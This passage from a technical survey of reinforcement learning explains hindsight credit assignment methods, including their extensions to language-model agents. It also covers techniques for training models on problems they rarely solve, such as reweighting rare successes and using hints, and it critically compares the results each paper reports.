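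The same reasoning applies to the policy gradient. Kim and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased when it uses the exact counterfactuals of any causal model that matches the environment's transition probabilities. A real episode is statistically indistinguishable from one generated by such a model, and within the model luck is independent of the action, which is all a baseline requires. An agent can therefore use whichever matching model gives the least variance, even if its counterfactuals are false. Mesnard and colleagues do not need to choose a model. If the summary is independent of the action, then under a mild additional assumption the data determine the counterfactual return given that summary, which equals the ordinary average return for that state, action and summary.

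The protection no longer holds if the model gets the average returns wrong. Kim and colleagues show that the bias can then be as large as the model's average error in expected returns times the largest possible length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$.

They tested the choice of model in RiverSwim, a task with six positions in a row. An agent can collect a tiny reward at one end or swim against the current to a large one at the other, which a random policy seldom reaches. They compared four ways of sharing luck that all give the same transition probabilities. Every average gradient pointed in almost exactly the correct direction, and the trained policies performed about equally well. Near the best policy, sharing luck roughly halved the variance in all four cases. Under the random policy, where the large reward is rare, it did not consistently reduce the variance.

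## Learning the hindsight model in practice (from 2021)

Hindsight credit assignment does not need a counterfactual model, but its hindsight probabilities were hard to learn even on small tasks. Harutyunyan and colleagues left larger tasks, where the hindsight model has to be a neural network, to future research.

The hindsight probabilities change whenever the policy does, which makes them difficult to learn. In the running example, a model trained while the agent chooses A and B equally often learns that B came before 2/3 of all rewards. Suppose the agent then shifts to choosing B 70% of the time, but the model still gives the old probabilities. The hindsight ratio is 0.333/0.3 = 1.11 for A and 0.667/0.7 = 0.95 for B, so the agent gives A more credit than B. The correct ratios are 0.59 for A and 1.18 for B.

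Dividing by the policy's probability also magnifies small errors in the hindsight model. If the agent chooses B only 1% of the time, the correct hindsight probability of B after a reward is 1.98%. A model that is off by one percentage point gives a ratio of 0.98 or 2.98 instead of 1.98. The first makes B look slightly worse than the policy's average, and the second makes it look about three times as good.

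### Building the policy into the model

Alipov and colleagues, in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the state-conditional method with neural networks and found that it made hardly any progress on Atari video games. Their first repair was to stop the model from having to learn the policy. By Bayes' rule, a hindsight probability is proportional to the policy's own probability times a factor for how well the action explains the outcome. The policy is already known, so the network only has to learn a correction $g$:

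$$h(a|s_t,s_k)=\frac{\pi(a|s_t)\,e^{g(a,s_t,s_k)}}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s_t)\,e^{g(a',s_t,s_k)}}$$

In the running example, the correct $g$ after a reward is $\log 2$ higher for B than for A, whatever the policy, so a model in this form would have stayed correct through the shift from 50% to 70% without retraining. In longer tasks, $g$ still has to change somewhat with the policy, because the agent's later actions also affect which outcomes it reaches. The form also helps at the start of training, when $g$ is close to zero. All ratios are then close to 1, so the agent barely changes its policy until the model has learned something.

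Another problem appeared in games with negative rewards. Suppose the model is still untrained and gives the same probabilities $h(a)$ whatever happened later. The update is then

$$G_t\sum_a h(a|s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s_t)$$

A positive return pulls the policy towards $h$, which does little harm. A negative return pushes it away from $h$, and the policy ends up putting all its probability on the action that is least likely under $h$, as happened in Pong. The remedy was to replace each reward with the one-step temporal-difference error, $r_k+\gamma V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)$, which averages zero when the values are correct, so that returns don't stay negative for long. With this change, ordinary A2C is a special case in which the action taken gets all the credit.

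The researchers tested both repairs on FrozenLake, a small grid in which the agent crosses ice with holes in it. They ran each method 100 times, without neural networks. The first repair improved results, and adding the second improved them further. When falling into a hole carried a penalty of 1, the agent with only the first repair learned to avoid the holes but never crossed the ice, while the agent with both did as well as it had without the penalty.

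For some games, the hindsight probability was also capped at three times the policy's probability. This limits how strongly the agent can reinforce actions it did not take.

The comparison with A2C covered 32 Atari games, with three runs of 50 million steps for each. The new method did better than A2C on 10 games, about equally well on 8 and worse on 12. On the other 2, it never improved on random play. These results are a big advance on a method that barely learned, but they don't justify replacing A2C.

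Some of the gains can also be explained more simply by the trained model giving credit mostly to actions shortly before a reward and very little to earlier ones. A2C can do something similar by ignoring everything more than a fixed number of steps ahead. With a cut-off of five steps, A2C matched the new method on StarGunner. On BeamRider it did not catch up at any of the four cut-offs tested, so in that game the model had learned something more useful than a time limit.

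Carnival, a shooting gallery game, is the closest example of the problem of rare outcomes. Its small targets are easy to hit at random, but a valuable windmill is almost entirely behind a block. Training capped every reward at 1, so a rare hit on the windmill counted no more than a hit on an easy target. A2C spent all its bullets on the easy targets, while the hindsight agent learned to hit the windmill.

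The failures came from the classifier. On Breakout and DemonAttack it sometimes predicted the wrong action with high confidence, probably because it had overfitted to a small amount of very similar recent data. The agent then strongly reinforced actions it had never taken. On Breakout this made the policy collapse unless the cap was in place.

### Estimating the ratio directly

Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023), in *Hindsight-DICE*, worked on the return-conditional version, where the advantage is $(1-\pi/h)\,G$. They found that dividing one network's output by another's gave wildly varying ratios and poor policies. They therefore trained a network to produce the ratio itself, using a technique from off-policy evaluation. For any two distributions $p$ and $q$, the function $x$ that minimizes

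$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_q[x^2]-\mathbb{E}_p[x]$$

is $x=p/q$, since at each point $\tfrac12qx^2-px$ is smallest there. In Hindsight-DICE, $p$ involves the policy's actions and $q$ the hindsight model's. The solution is $\pi/h$ divided by the probability of the return, so a further network predicts that probability and the method multiplies by it.

The tests used two grid worlds, a simulated lunar lander and four simulated robots, with three runs each. In every test, the agent received its total reward only at the end of the episode. Hindsight-DICE clearly beat PPO on the grid worlds, the lander and two of the robots, and did about as well on the other two. On the lander and one of the robots, the gap was larger when episodes were longer.

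It's less clear that hindsight caused these gains. Velu and colleagues give the ratios for one important position in a grid world, where left leads into fire and right leads to a diamond.

| Action | Final return | $\pi/h$ by division | $\pi/h$ from Hindsight-DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −100 | 0.006 | 0.139 |
| Left | 69 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| Right | −100 | 4.019 | 0.139 |
| Right | 69 | 1.949 | 0.014 |

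The new ratios vary much less, and Velu and colleagues suggest that this is why the method works. But at this position, the ratios for a given return are almost identical for the two actions, so they barely help identify which action deserves the credit. They also can't exceed 1 in the default setup, because both networks have outputs between 0 and 1. The factor $1-\pi/h$ is between 0.86 and 0.99 in all four rows, so the advantage is nearly equal to the plain return. The three baselines did not include PPO with plain returns and no critic, which would show how much hindsight added.

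Velu and colleagues also found that retraining the extra networks up to 50 times less often than the policy made hardly any difference, which fits this reading. They think the larger amount of data made up for its age. Being out of date may also matter little for a ratio that contains so little information about the action.

They expect the method to struggle when returns are always 0 or 1, as in the running example, because the model then gets too few different returns to learn from.

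### When the later state reveals the action

A classifier can estimate probabilities accurately and still credit irrelevant actions. In one BeamRider sequence, the agent had already fired and was about to hit its target. Alipov and colleagues' classifier credited every action that kept the spaceship where it was. These actions had no effect on the hit, but they made the exact final state more likely because that state included the spaceship's position.

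Meulemans and colleagues showed how far this can go. Suppose that a later state always reveals which action the agent took earlier. The hindsight probability is then 1 for that action and 0 for every other, so the ratio is $1/\pi$ for the action taken and 0 for the rest. Putting this into the all-action gradient gives

$$\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s_t)\,\frac{h(a|s_t,s_k)}{\pi_\theta(a|s_t)}\,r_k=\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}\,r_k=r_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

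This is REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient without a baseline. All the work of learning a hindsight model has achieved nothing.

Complete revelation is an extreme case, but partial revelation is common. A policy needs detailed observations to act well, and almost every action leaves some trace in observations that are detailed enough. Camera images and records of past observations are especially likely to contain such traces. In the key-and-door task, the state has to include whether the agent is carrying the key. Every apple the agent collects on the way to the door then counts as evidence for or against picking up the key, even though the key has no effect on the apples.

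Their answer, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), conditions on the reward instead of the state. More generally it conditions on an outcome $u$, which can be the reward itself or learned features of the object that gave it. The gradient is

$$\sum_t\Big[r_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)+\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s_t)\sum_{k\ge1}\Big(\frac{h(a|s_t,u_{t+k})}{\pi_\theta(a|s_t)}-1\Big)r_{t+k}\Big]$$

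This is unbiased if the hindsight probabilities are exact and the earlier state and action don't help predict the reward once $u$ is known. Among outcomes that meet this second condition, less detail is better. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for one decision and one final reward, the variance is lowest when $u$ is the reward alone. It rises as $u$ contains more information, so it is higher when $u$ is the full state and highest for REINFORCE.

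Extra detail adds variance because the agent treats equivalent successes as different. If it reaches the treasure from the left, an update based on the full state makes treasure from the left more likely and treasure from the right less likely, though both give the same reward. These errors cancel over many episodes but make individual updates noisier.

### Measuring bias and variance

Meulemans and colleagues measured the quality of gradient estimates by comparing them with the true gradient. They used a version of the key-and-door task simple enough to calculate the true gradient exactly, with apples of varying value and 100 steps between the key and the door.

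With exact hindsight probabilities, COCOA solved the task almost at once, as fast as an agent with a perfect action-value function. Both of Harutyunyan and colleagues' methods did barely better than REINFORCE. The state-conditional method had high variance, as expected from the theory, and the return-conditional method was biased even with exact probabilities.

When the agents had to learn their models, COCOA still learned fastest across 30 runs. Errors in the learned model can bias its gradient, but the reduction in variance outweighed this bias. Its signal-to-noise ratio remained the highest even when the researchers used considerably biased probabilities. An agent with a learned action-value function did worse, although it had matched COCOA when given the exact function. The learned function has to predict the total of all future rewards, including the apples, whereas COCOA can learn that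 the key has no influence on the apples and give them zero weight.

COCOA's advantage grew with the distance between key and door. Its signal-to-noise ratio stayed roughly constant, while the ratio for the other methods, including the state-conditional one, fell in inverse proportion to the distance because every extra apple added noise.

COCOA's performance depends on the network as well as the choice of outcome. Simple counting would again give the Monte Carlo estimate. COCOA improves on that estimate when its network learns from many rewards that the apples are irrelevant and applies this to new episodes.

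Different outcomes can also have the same reward. When the researchers gave the treasure the same value as one kind of apple, the version of COCOA that conditions on the reward's value could no longer distinguish the two and did noticeably worse. The version with learned features was unaffected. Continuous rewards can cause the opposite problem. If every state has its own reward value, the reward identifies the state, and COCOA has the same weakness as the method it replaced.

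### Immediate rewards

The first term in COCOA's gradient is an ordinary REINFORCE update for the reward that arrives with the action. Ramesh, He and colleagues showed in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2026) that this term can overwhelm the rest of the gradient. It did little harm in the key-and-door task, because no noisy reward arrives when the agent picks up the key.

They tested it on a task named after the decision to take an umbrella in the morning. At the first of 50 steps, the agent should choose the action that matches a signal, and its later actions don't affect the reward. It receives a random reward of −0.08 or 0.12 at each step, and at the end it gets 0.02 if the first choice was right and −0.02 if it was wrong. The total of the random rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.7, around 35 times the size of the reward for the first choice. COCOA learned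 slowly here even with exact hindsight probabilities, because at every step it attributed the random reward to the latest action.

The correction, called R-HCA, applies the hindsight ratio to the immediate reward too, so the inner sum starts at $k=0$:

$$\sum_t\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s_t)\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\,\frac{h_k(a|s_t,r_{t+k})}{\pi_\theta(a|s_t)}\,r_{t+k}$$

A random reward that doesn't depend on the action has a ratio of 1 for every action, and it drops out.

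The proof that this helps is short. Take a single decision followed by one reward, where COCOA's estimate is $\hat g_{\text{COCOA}}=R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A|S)$. Once the state and reward are known, the only thing left to chance is which action the agent took. Averaging over that action with the exact hindsight probabilities gives R-HCA's estimate. The law of total variance then splits COCOA's variance in two:

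$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_{\text{COCOA}})=\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_{\text{R-HCA}})+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_{\text{COCOA}}\mid S,R)\big]$$

The last term can't be negative, so R-HCA never has the higher variance in this setting. Ramesh and colleagues extend the result to longer tasks in which the only reward comes at the end.

They illustrated it with two actions whose rewards average −0.5 and 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 5. When the policy chose each action equally often, the variance of the gradient over 1,000 samples was 5.99 for COCOA and 0.11 for R-HCA. When it chose the better action 90% of the time, the variances were 2.17 and 0.01.

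The comparison behind the 54-fold reduction gives R-HCA the exact hindsight probabilities, which already identify the better action, so the reduction is not evidence of a similar saving in data. Under the even policy, a positive reward is more likely to have come from the better action, and a negative reward from the worse one. R-HCA's estimate is therefore positive whatever the reward is, which is the correct sign in every episode.

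The results with learned models are better evidence. Over 10 runs of the umbrella task, R-HCA learned fastest, followed by COCOA. Both beat actor-critic methods with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.8 and 1. Conditioning on the state gave no improvement over the actor-critic methods, as expected from Meulemans and colleagues' argument, because the state in this task records the first action.

### Where the older methods win

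R-HCA does not always have lower variance than COCOA. Ramesh and colleagues constructed a task where every action brings an immediate reward of 1, followed by a reward of −5 or −15. COCOA's variance was 36.22 and R-HCA's was 44.44. The immediate reward doesn't help identify the better action, but it has the opposite sign to the later reward and cancels some of the noise, much as a baseline would. R-HCA removes the immediate reward and loses this benefit. The effect requires immediate and later effects to be closely linked at the same decision, so it should matter less when the important choice comes long before its result.

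The comparison with actor-critic methods matters more in practice. In the Planned Catch task, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit but loses control of it after a set number of steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 for catching the fruit and −1 for missing it. Each step also gives a meaningless reward, and the researchers varied its size.

When these meaningless rewards were 1.5 or −1.5 and the agent had control for only 4 of the 39 steps, R-HCA did well and the actor-critic method failed almost completely. When the agent kept control to the end, the two methods did about equally well. When the meaningless rewards were 0.5 or −0.5, the actor-critic method was best at nearly every setting, even though the final reward was still small compared with the total noise.

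R-HCA's performance hardly changed across these settings, so it is reliable on hard problems but does no better on easy ones. On CartPole, where an agent balances a pole and gets a reward at every step, the actor-critic method learned slightly faster. On the lunar lander, it far outperformed all the hindsight methods. Velu and colleagues had reported the reverse on the lander, but they withheld all rewards until the end, while Ramesh and colleagues kept the usual ones for speed, tilt and leg contact. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that when a reward has several causes, the model has difficulty identifying which action was responsible.

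A hindsight model therefore seems worthwhile when the result of a decision is both long delayed and very noisy. If either condition is missing, a value function is usually enough and is easier to use.

### Asking a language model to judge its own actions

Agents built on language models often receive a reward long after the actions that led to it, and GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. Training a separate hindsight classifier would be difficult because each action is a piece of text, not a choice from a short list.

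Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the language model itself as the hindsight model. After an attempt ends, their method, HCAPO, adds the outcome to the prompt and computes the probability the model assigns to each action it took, averaged over the action's tokens. This takes only about 8% of training time because the model doesn't generate any new text. HCAPO gives more credit to actions that are more probable than the others in the attempt, and adds this credit to the usual GRPO advantage. In successful attempts it discards negative corrections, so that a wrong estimate can't reduce the credit of an action that may have helped.

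HCAPO follows the theory only loosely in two places. The denominator of the hindsight ratio should be an action's probability without the outcome, but HCAPO never computes this. It divides by the average hindsight score of all actions in the attempt instead. Suppose giving the model the outcome leaves one action's probability at 0.95 and raises another's from 0.2 to 0.6. The correct ratios are 1 and 3. HCAPO's weights are 1.23 and 0.77, so the first, obvious action gets more credit even though it made no difference.

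HCAPO also multiplies an action's ratio by the return of the attempt containing that action, whereas the 2019 formula averages over attempts that began with any action. With exact ratios, HCAPO would value A at 0.00067 and B at 0.0027 in the running example, which turns a twofold difference into a fourfold one. The actions are still ranked correctly, so this may do little harm in practice.

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) fixes the first of these problems. Its method scores each action with and without the outcome in the prompt, multiplies the return by the ratio of the two scores, and compares the result only with those of other actions taken from the same state. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 75.8% of the time with returns weighted by only the score that included the outcome, and 79.4% with returns weighted by the ratio. The gain is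 not much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.7 points for the full method. Success fell to 60.9% when the ratio was applied to the action but not to the actions it was compared with.

Both methods measure how plausible an action is under the model, given the result, rather than its true hindsight probability. Chakrabarti and Indurthi state that this is relevance, not causal contribution. Tan and colleagues add that smaller models may be worse at this, and that prompts containing the outcome differ from the model's training data.

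### Computing hindsight from pooled attempts

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid asking the model anything. They assume that each action leads to exactly one next state and that the only reward is for success at the end. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the probability of eventually succeeding from state $s$. The probability of success after an action is then the success probability of the state it leads to, $s'$, so the hindsight ratio is

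$$\frac{h(a|s,\text{success})}{\pi(a|s)}=\frac{P(\text{success}|s,a)}{P(\text{success}|s)}=\frac{\Phi(s')}{\Phi(s)}$$

Instead of a distribution over every possible text, the method has to estimate only one number per state. It does this by merging a group of eight attempts into a graph, in which identical states become a single point. Successful endings have a value of 1 and failures 0. Every other state gets the average value of the states that followed it, times 0.95 so that detours cost something:

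$$\hat\Phi(s)=0.95\sum_a\hat q(a|s)\,\hat\Phi(s')$$

Here $\hat q(a|s)$ is the share of visits to $s$ in which the agent took action $a$. The credit for a step is $\log\hat\Phi(s')-\log\hat\Phi(s)$, where $\hat\Phi$ has a floor of 0.01 to keep the logarithms finite. The method compares this credit among the actions taken from the same state and adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

Zhu and colleagues note that under these assumptions $\Phi$ is the value function. When the method compares actions from the same state, $\log\hat\Phi(s)$ is equal for all of them and cancels, so the value of the next state determines their ranking. The method bootstraps repeatedly on a pooled set of episodes until the estimates settle. The hindsight derivation gives a reason for using differences of logarithms, but the method needs less data because it pools episodes, which also helped Sutton's learner in 1988.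 A failed attempt can now help if it passed through a state from which another attempt succeeded.

The formula still has the earlier problems with attempts that never reach a common state and different states that look alike. Random transitions add another problem, because the formula credits an action for a lucky transition that follows it. In the running example, an episode that takes A and happens to reach M would give A a ratio of 0.01/0.0015 = 6.7, while the correct ratio is 0.67.

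The method adds little computation. Building the graph and computing the credits took 0.14 seconds per training iteration, or 0.06% of the total. A test of the averaging rule suggests that it matters which values the graph passes back. Using the average gave 95.7% success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. Using only the best next state, which ranks states by their shortest path to the goal, gave 90.1%. This ranking can favor a state with one lucky route to success over a state from which most attempts succeed.

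### Comparing the gains

All three methods improved considerably on GRPO. The table gives each paper's reported success rates for the same model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. GiGPO is an earlier method that compares the later returns of actions taken from the same state, without using hindsight.

| New method | Task | GRPO | GiGPO | New method's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
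| HCAPO | WebShop | 66.1% | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| GraphHCA | ALFWorld | 73.4% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| GraphHCA | WebShop | 75.4% | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| RELACE | ALFWorld | 83.3% | 94.3% | 97.7% |
| RELACE | WebShop | 75.0% | 78.4% | 82.3% |

GiGPO had already achieved most of HCAPO's improvement over GRPO. HCAPO leads GiGPO by 1 point or less, well within the variation between HCAPO's three runs, although an optional version that spreads credit over neighbouring steps reached 96.9% on ALFWorld. HCAPO did shorten the average WebShop attempt, from about 7.8 steps under GRPO to 5.8.

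The baselines also differ from paper to paper. GRPO's result on ALFWorld ranges from 73.4% to 83.3% with the same model, which is a larger gap than those among the step-level methods. Tan and colleagues took their baseline results from earlier publications. On WebShop, the later papers report about 75% for plain GRPO, which is higher than HCAPO's 73.8%. The evidence that step-level credit helps is therefore strong on ALFWorld and weaker on WebShop, and it isn't enough to tell which of the newer methods is best. GraphHCA and RELACE get similar results in different ways, and neither paper tests the other's method.

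The benchmarks also provide little evidence about very rare success, since even GRPO eventually succeeds in most attempts. HCAPO and RELACE multiply their hindsight weights by the return, so a failed attempt with a return of zero gets a weighted return of zero at every step. GraphHCA needs at least one success in the group, because otherwise every state has a value of zero. At the running example's success rate of 0.0015, all eight attempts in a group fail 98.8% of the time, and then none of these methods has any credit to distribute.

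## Language models on problems they almost never solve (from 2025)

When every attempt in a group fails, every group-relative advantage is zero, so the group adds nothing to the gradient. With a success rate of $p$ and $K$ attempts, the chance of a useful group, with at least one success and one failure, is

$$1-(1-p)^K-p^K$$

At $p=0.001$ this is 0.8% for a group of 8 and about 6% for a group of 64. The difficulty decreases quickly as success becomes more common. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that 18.5% of groups of 16 contain no successes at a success rate of 0.1, and only 2.8% at a rate of 0.2.

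The main problem with an all-fail group is its lack of successes, rather than GRPO's baseline. If the baseline were the true success rate of 0.001, each failed attempt would have an advantage of −0.001 instead of zero, and the group would produce some gradient. But failures would supply only 0.1% of the expected gradient, and successes would supply the rest.

In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 200 short Python tasks, with four attempts per group. All advantages were zero in 74% of groups, and the reward stayed near zero for about 600 steps. Some of those groups may have succeeded on all four attempts, but 83% of attempts failed overall, so at least 63% of all groups must have failed on all four. The failures were also unevenly spread across groups. If every attempt had had the same 17% chance of success,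 all four attempts would have had the same result in only about 47% of groups.

How often this happens varies a lot with the model and the problems. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, found that Llama-3.2-3B never solved 40.2% of the mathematics problems during GRPO training, compared with 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B. On a different problem set, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, found that an untrained Qwen3-4B solved fewer than half the problems when given 32 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to log the share of unanimous groups from the first step, because learning can stop while the other metrics still look fine.

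### The case for sampling more

The simplest remedy is to make more attempts. This needs no reference solutions and doesn't change the task or the reward, so it can't teach the model to solve a different problem from the one it will face.

Reinforcement learning can also work on problems that a model appears unable to solve. Qu and colleagues collected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B failed to solve in 128 attempts each. Training on only these problems with ordinary GRPO, using groups of eight attempts, raised the success rate of a single attempt from 0.57% to 13.55%. By the rule of three, 128 failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 2.3%, so the model could probably already solve many of these problems, but only rarely. When they trained on a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until a lucky success, and then the model learned quickly.

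A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ needs about $1/p$ attempts per success, however the developer groups them. At a success rate of 0.1, 32 attempts include at least one success 97% of the time. At 0.001, the model needs 1,000 attempts on average, or about 23 million tokens if the attempts are as long as DeepSeek-R1's.

With a fixed budget, larger groups also mean fewer updates. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) doubled the group size from 8 to 16 at equal training compute, and accuracy on held-out hard problems rose only from 30.1% to 31.7%. Many developers instead discard groups in which every attempt receives the same reward, and train on other problems. This makes training more efficient, but as Liao and colleagues point out, it steers the model towards easier problems.

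### Weighting rare successes more heavily

Ordinary training maximizes the average success rate over all problems. Raising one problem's rate from 0.001 to 0.002 therefore counts as much as raising another's from 0.5 to 0.501, although the first change halves the wait for a success and the second hardly matters. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximizing the average logarithm of the success rate instead. Its method, MaxRL, follows from the gradient of the logarithm:

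$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

A problem with a success rate of 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000, and one with a rate of 0.5 gets a weight of 2.

The model doesn't know $p$, but it doesn't need to. The success rate is the total probability of all correct answers $y$, so

$$\nabla_\theta p=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\mid y\text{ correct}\big]$$

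Dividing by $p$ leaves the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over correct answers only. With $S$ successes in $K$ attempts, MaxRL therefore divides by $S$ where a plain policy gradient divides by $K$:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{K}R_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)\quad\text{if } S\ge1,\qquad \hat g=0\quad\text{if } S=0$$

The second case limits the method. Since the estimate is zero whenever all attempts fail, its average is $\nabla_\theta\log p$ times the chance of at least one success, and the effective weight on $\nabla_\theta p$ is

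$$\frac{1-(1-p)^K}{p}$$

For very small $p$ this is close to $K$, not $1/p$. In practice MaxRL also subtracts the group mean, which gives each attempt an advantage of $(R_i-\bar R)/\bar R$, where $\bar R$ is the mean return of the group. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of 7 and each failure gets −1. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting the mean changes the exponent from $K$ to $K-1$. The average weights for groups of eight are as follows.

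| Method | Weight at $p=0.001$ | Weight at $p=0.5$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| MaxRL | 7.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Exact gradient of $\log p$ | 1,000 | 2 | 500 |

MaxRL favours hard problems more than GRPO does, but with eight attempts per problem it falls far short of its target. More attempts bring its objective closer to that target and also reduce noise.

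Reweighting makes better use of a success, but the model must first produce one. It helps by dividing the model's learning differently among many problems, so it does nothing for an agent with only one. Multiplying every update for that problem by 7 scales the signal and the noise equally, so the agent in the running example would still need 24,000 episodes to rank A and B.

The clearest demonstration is image classification on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so a random guess is right about 0.1% of the time. The classifier guesses a class and is told only whether it was right. A plain policy gradient with a baseline made no meaningful progress, even with very many guesses per image. Given enough guesses, MaxRL came close to ordinary supervised training, which exactly maximizes the log-probability of the correct class that MaxRL approximates. On a maze task with a million training mazes,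 MaxRL with 16 attempts per maze beat GRPO with 128.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 math problems, with 16 attempts at each. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. The larger gain was in coverage, the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to match MaxRL's coverage. MaxRL also produced at least one correct answer to a larger share of the problems during training. Reweighting therefore can make groups in which every attempt fails less common later, although it can't help the model learn from such a group when one occurs.

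*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compared MaxRL with REINFORCE in a different training setup and found that MaxRL had slightly lower mathematics accuracy (23.99% against 24.81%) but higher coverage. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, compared many such weightings on 25,000 programming problems. Concentrating on hard problems made updates more informative but noisier, because fewer attempts contributed to them. Because of this trade-off, it was better to emphasise hard problems early in training and medium ones later.

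Qu and colleagues trained models directly for coverage on their hard problems, and the models solved fewer of them as the objective counted more attempts. They did not test MaxRL, but its gradient is a weighted sum of coverage gradients, so this result is a reason to be cautious about MaxRL when successes are almost absent.

SERA combines reweighting with more sampling of hard problems. It uses success rates from earlier passes over the data to move attempts from easy problems to hard ones, keeping the total fixed, so that MaxRL's shortfall is about the same for every problem. On Qwen3-4B, this raised coverage at 512 attempts by 8 percentage points on BeyondAIME, a competition benchmark. But SERA gives no attempts to the very hardest problems, those whose chance of a useful group is too low even at the maximum group size.

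### Starting closer to a solution

Hints address the first obstacle, the number of whole attempts that learning requires, by making success common. POPE takes a human-written solution and finds the shortest opening passage from which the model succeeds at least once. It then instructs the model to continue from that passage. It trains on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted problems, but never trains the model to imitate the solution. Without hints, success rates on the 256 hard problems were as follows.

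| Training problems | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard, with and without hints | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard, plus 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Hard, with and without hints, plus 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Hints raised the single-attempt success rate only 2 points above ordinary training on the hard problems. They helped far more when the training data also included easy problems, as it normally does. In that case, the model improves on problems that already give rewards, which can stall its progress on the rest. Researchers call this ray interference. Training the model to imitate full human solutions did much worse than training with or without hints, with a single-attempt success rate of 2.0%, probably because people write solutions so differently from how the model reasons.

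Liao and colleagues' method, SAGE, lets the model write its own hints. When all attempts at a problem fail, the model summarizes a reference solution as a plan, without revealing the whole solution. If the next group of attempts also fails, the next hint is more detailed, up to three levels. Across three models tested without hints, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 1.2 to 2.0 points higher than with GRPO. Training took 2.3 times as long as GRPO for the same number of steps, so GRPO might have closed some of this gap with the same computing time. A faster version, which chooses the hint level based on the previous pass, took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and gained 0.2 to 1.1 points.

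Every ten steps, Beliaev's AdaPrefix-GRPO lengthens or shortens its hints to keep the average success rate near 50%, where rewards within a group vary most. Harder problems get slightly longer hints. In the last fifth of training, the method shortens all the hints to nothing. On 1,000 held-out hard problems without hints, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.2% with this method, compared with 30.1% with GRPO and 36.2% with hints of fixed length. All three had the same training budget, apart from a one-time calibration that Beliaev did not count. Because hinted attempts are shorter, AdaPrefix-GRPO went through the data about twice while GRPO went through it once. But GRPO remained far behind even when it ran for as many steps, so the extra pass doesn't explain the gain.

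The gain was 22 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 9 points for a 4-billion-parameter one, which fits the idea that weaker models have more problems they never solve. These are the largest improvements from any hint method here, but they come from a single author who has not released the training code.

### Does the skill transfer?

A hinted problem resembles a simulator that makes a rare event common, but hint methods usually leave out the importance weight that would correct for the change. The correction would be useless anyway because the weight would be tiny. In AdaPrefix-GRPO, the hint is the opening of the answer, so the weight would be the probability that the model writes that opening unaided, which is about $10^{-30}$ for 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. Without the correction, the gradient raises the success rate on the hinted problem, but this does not guarantee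 that the unhinted success rate will also rise.

Pooling doesn't provide a guarantee either, because attempts with and without a hint never share a state when the state is the whole text so far. Any transfer between them has to come from the network generalizing across similar texts.

Qu and colleagues tested this explanation. Models that reason at length often revisit earlier steps, so a hinted attempt may return to points the model could have reached without the hint. When the researchers told the model not to repeat or refer to any part of the hint, it solved more hinted problems but fewer unhinted ones. Success with a hint is therefore a poor measure of what the model has learned, and the overlap between hinted and unhinted reasoning seems to matter.

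Liao and colleagues sampled answers with a hint and then trained the model to give them without it. Average accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.5%, likely because the update used answers from one distribution to train another without correcting for the difference.

The held-out results without hints are the best evidence of transfer. AdaPrefix-GRPO still reached 44.8% when hints stayed available until the end of training, so most of the transfer did not depend on withdrawing them.

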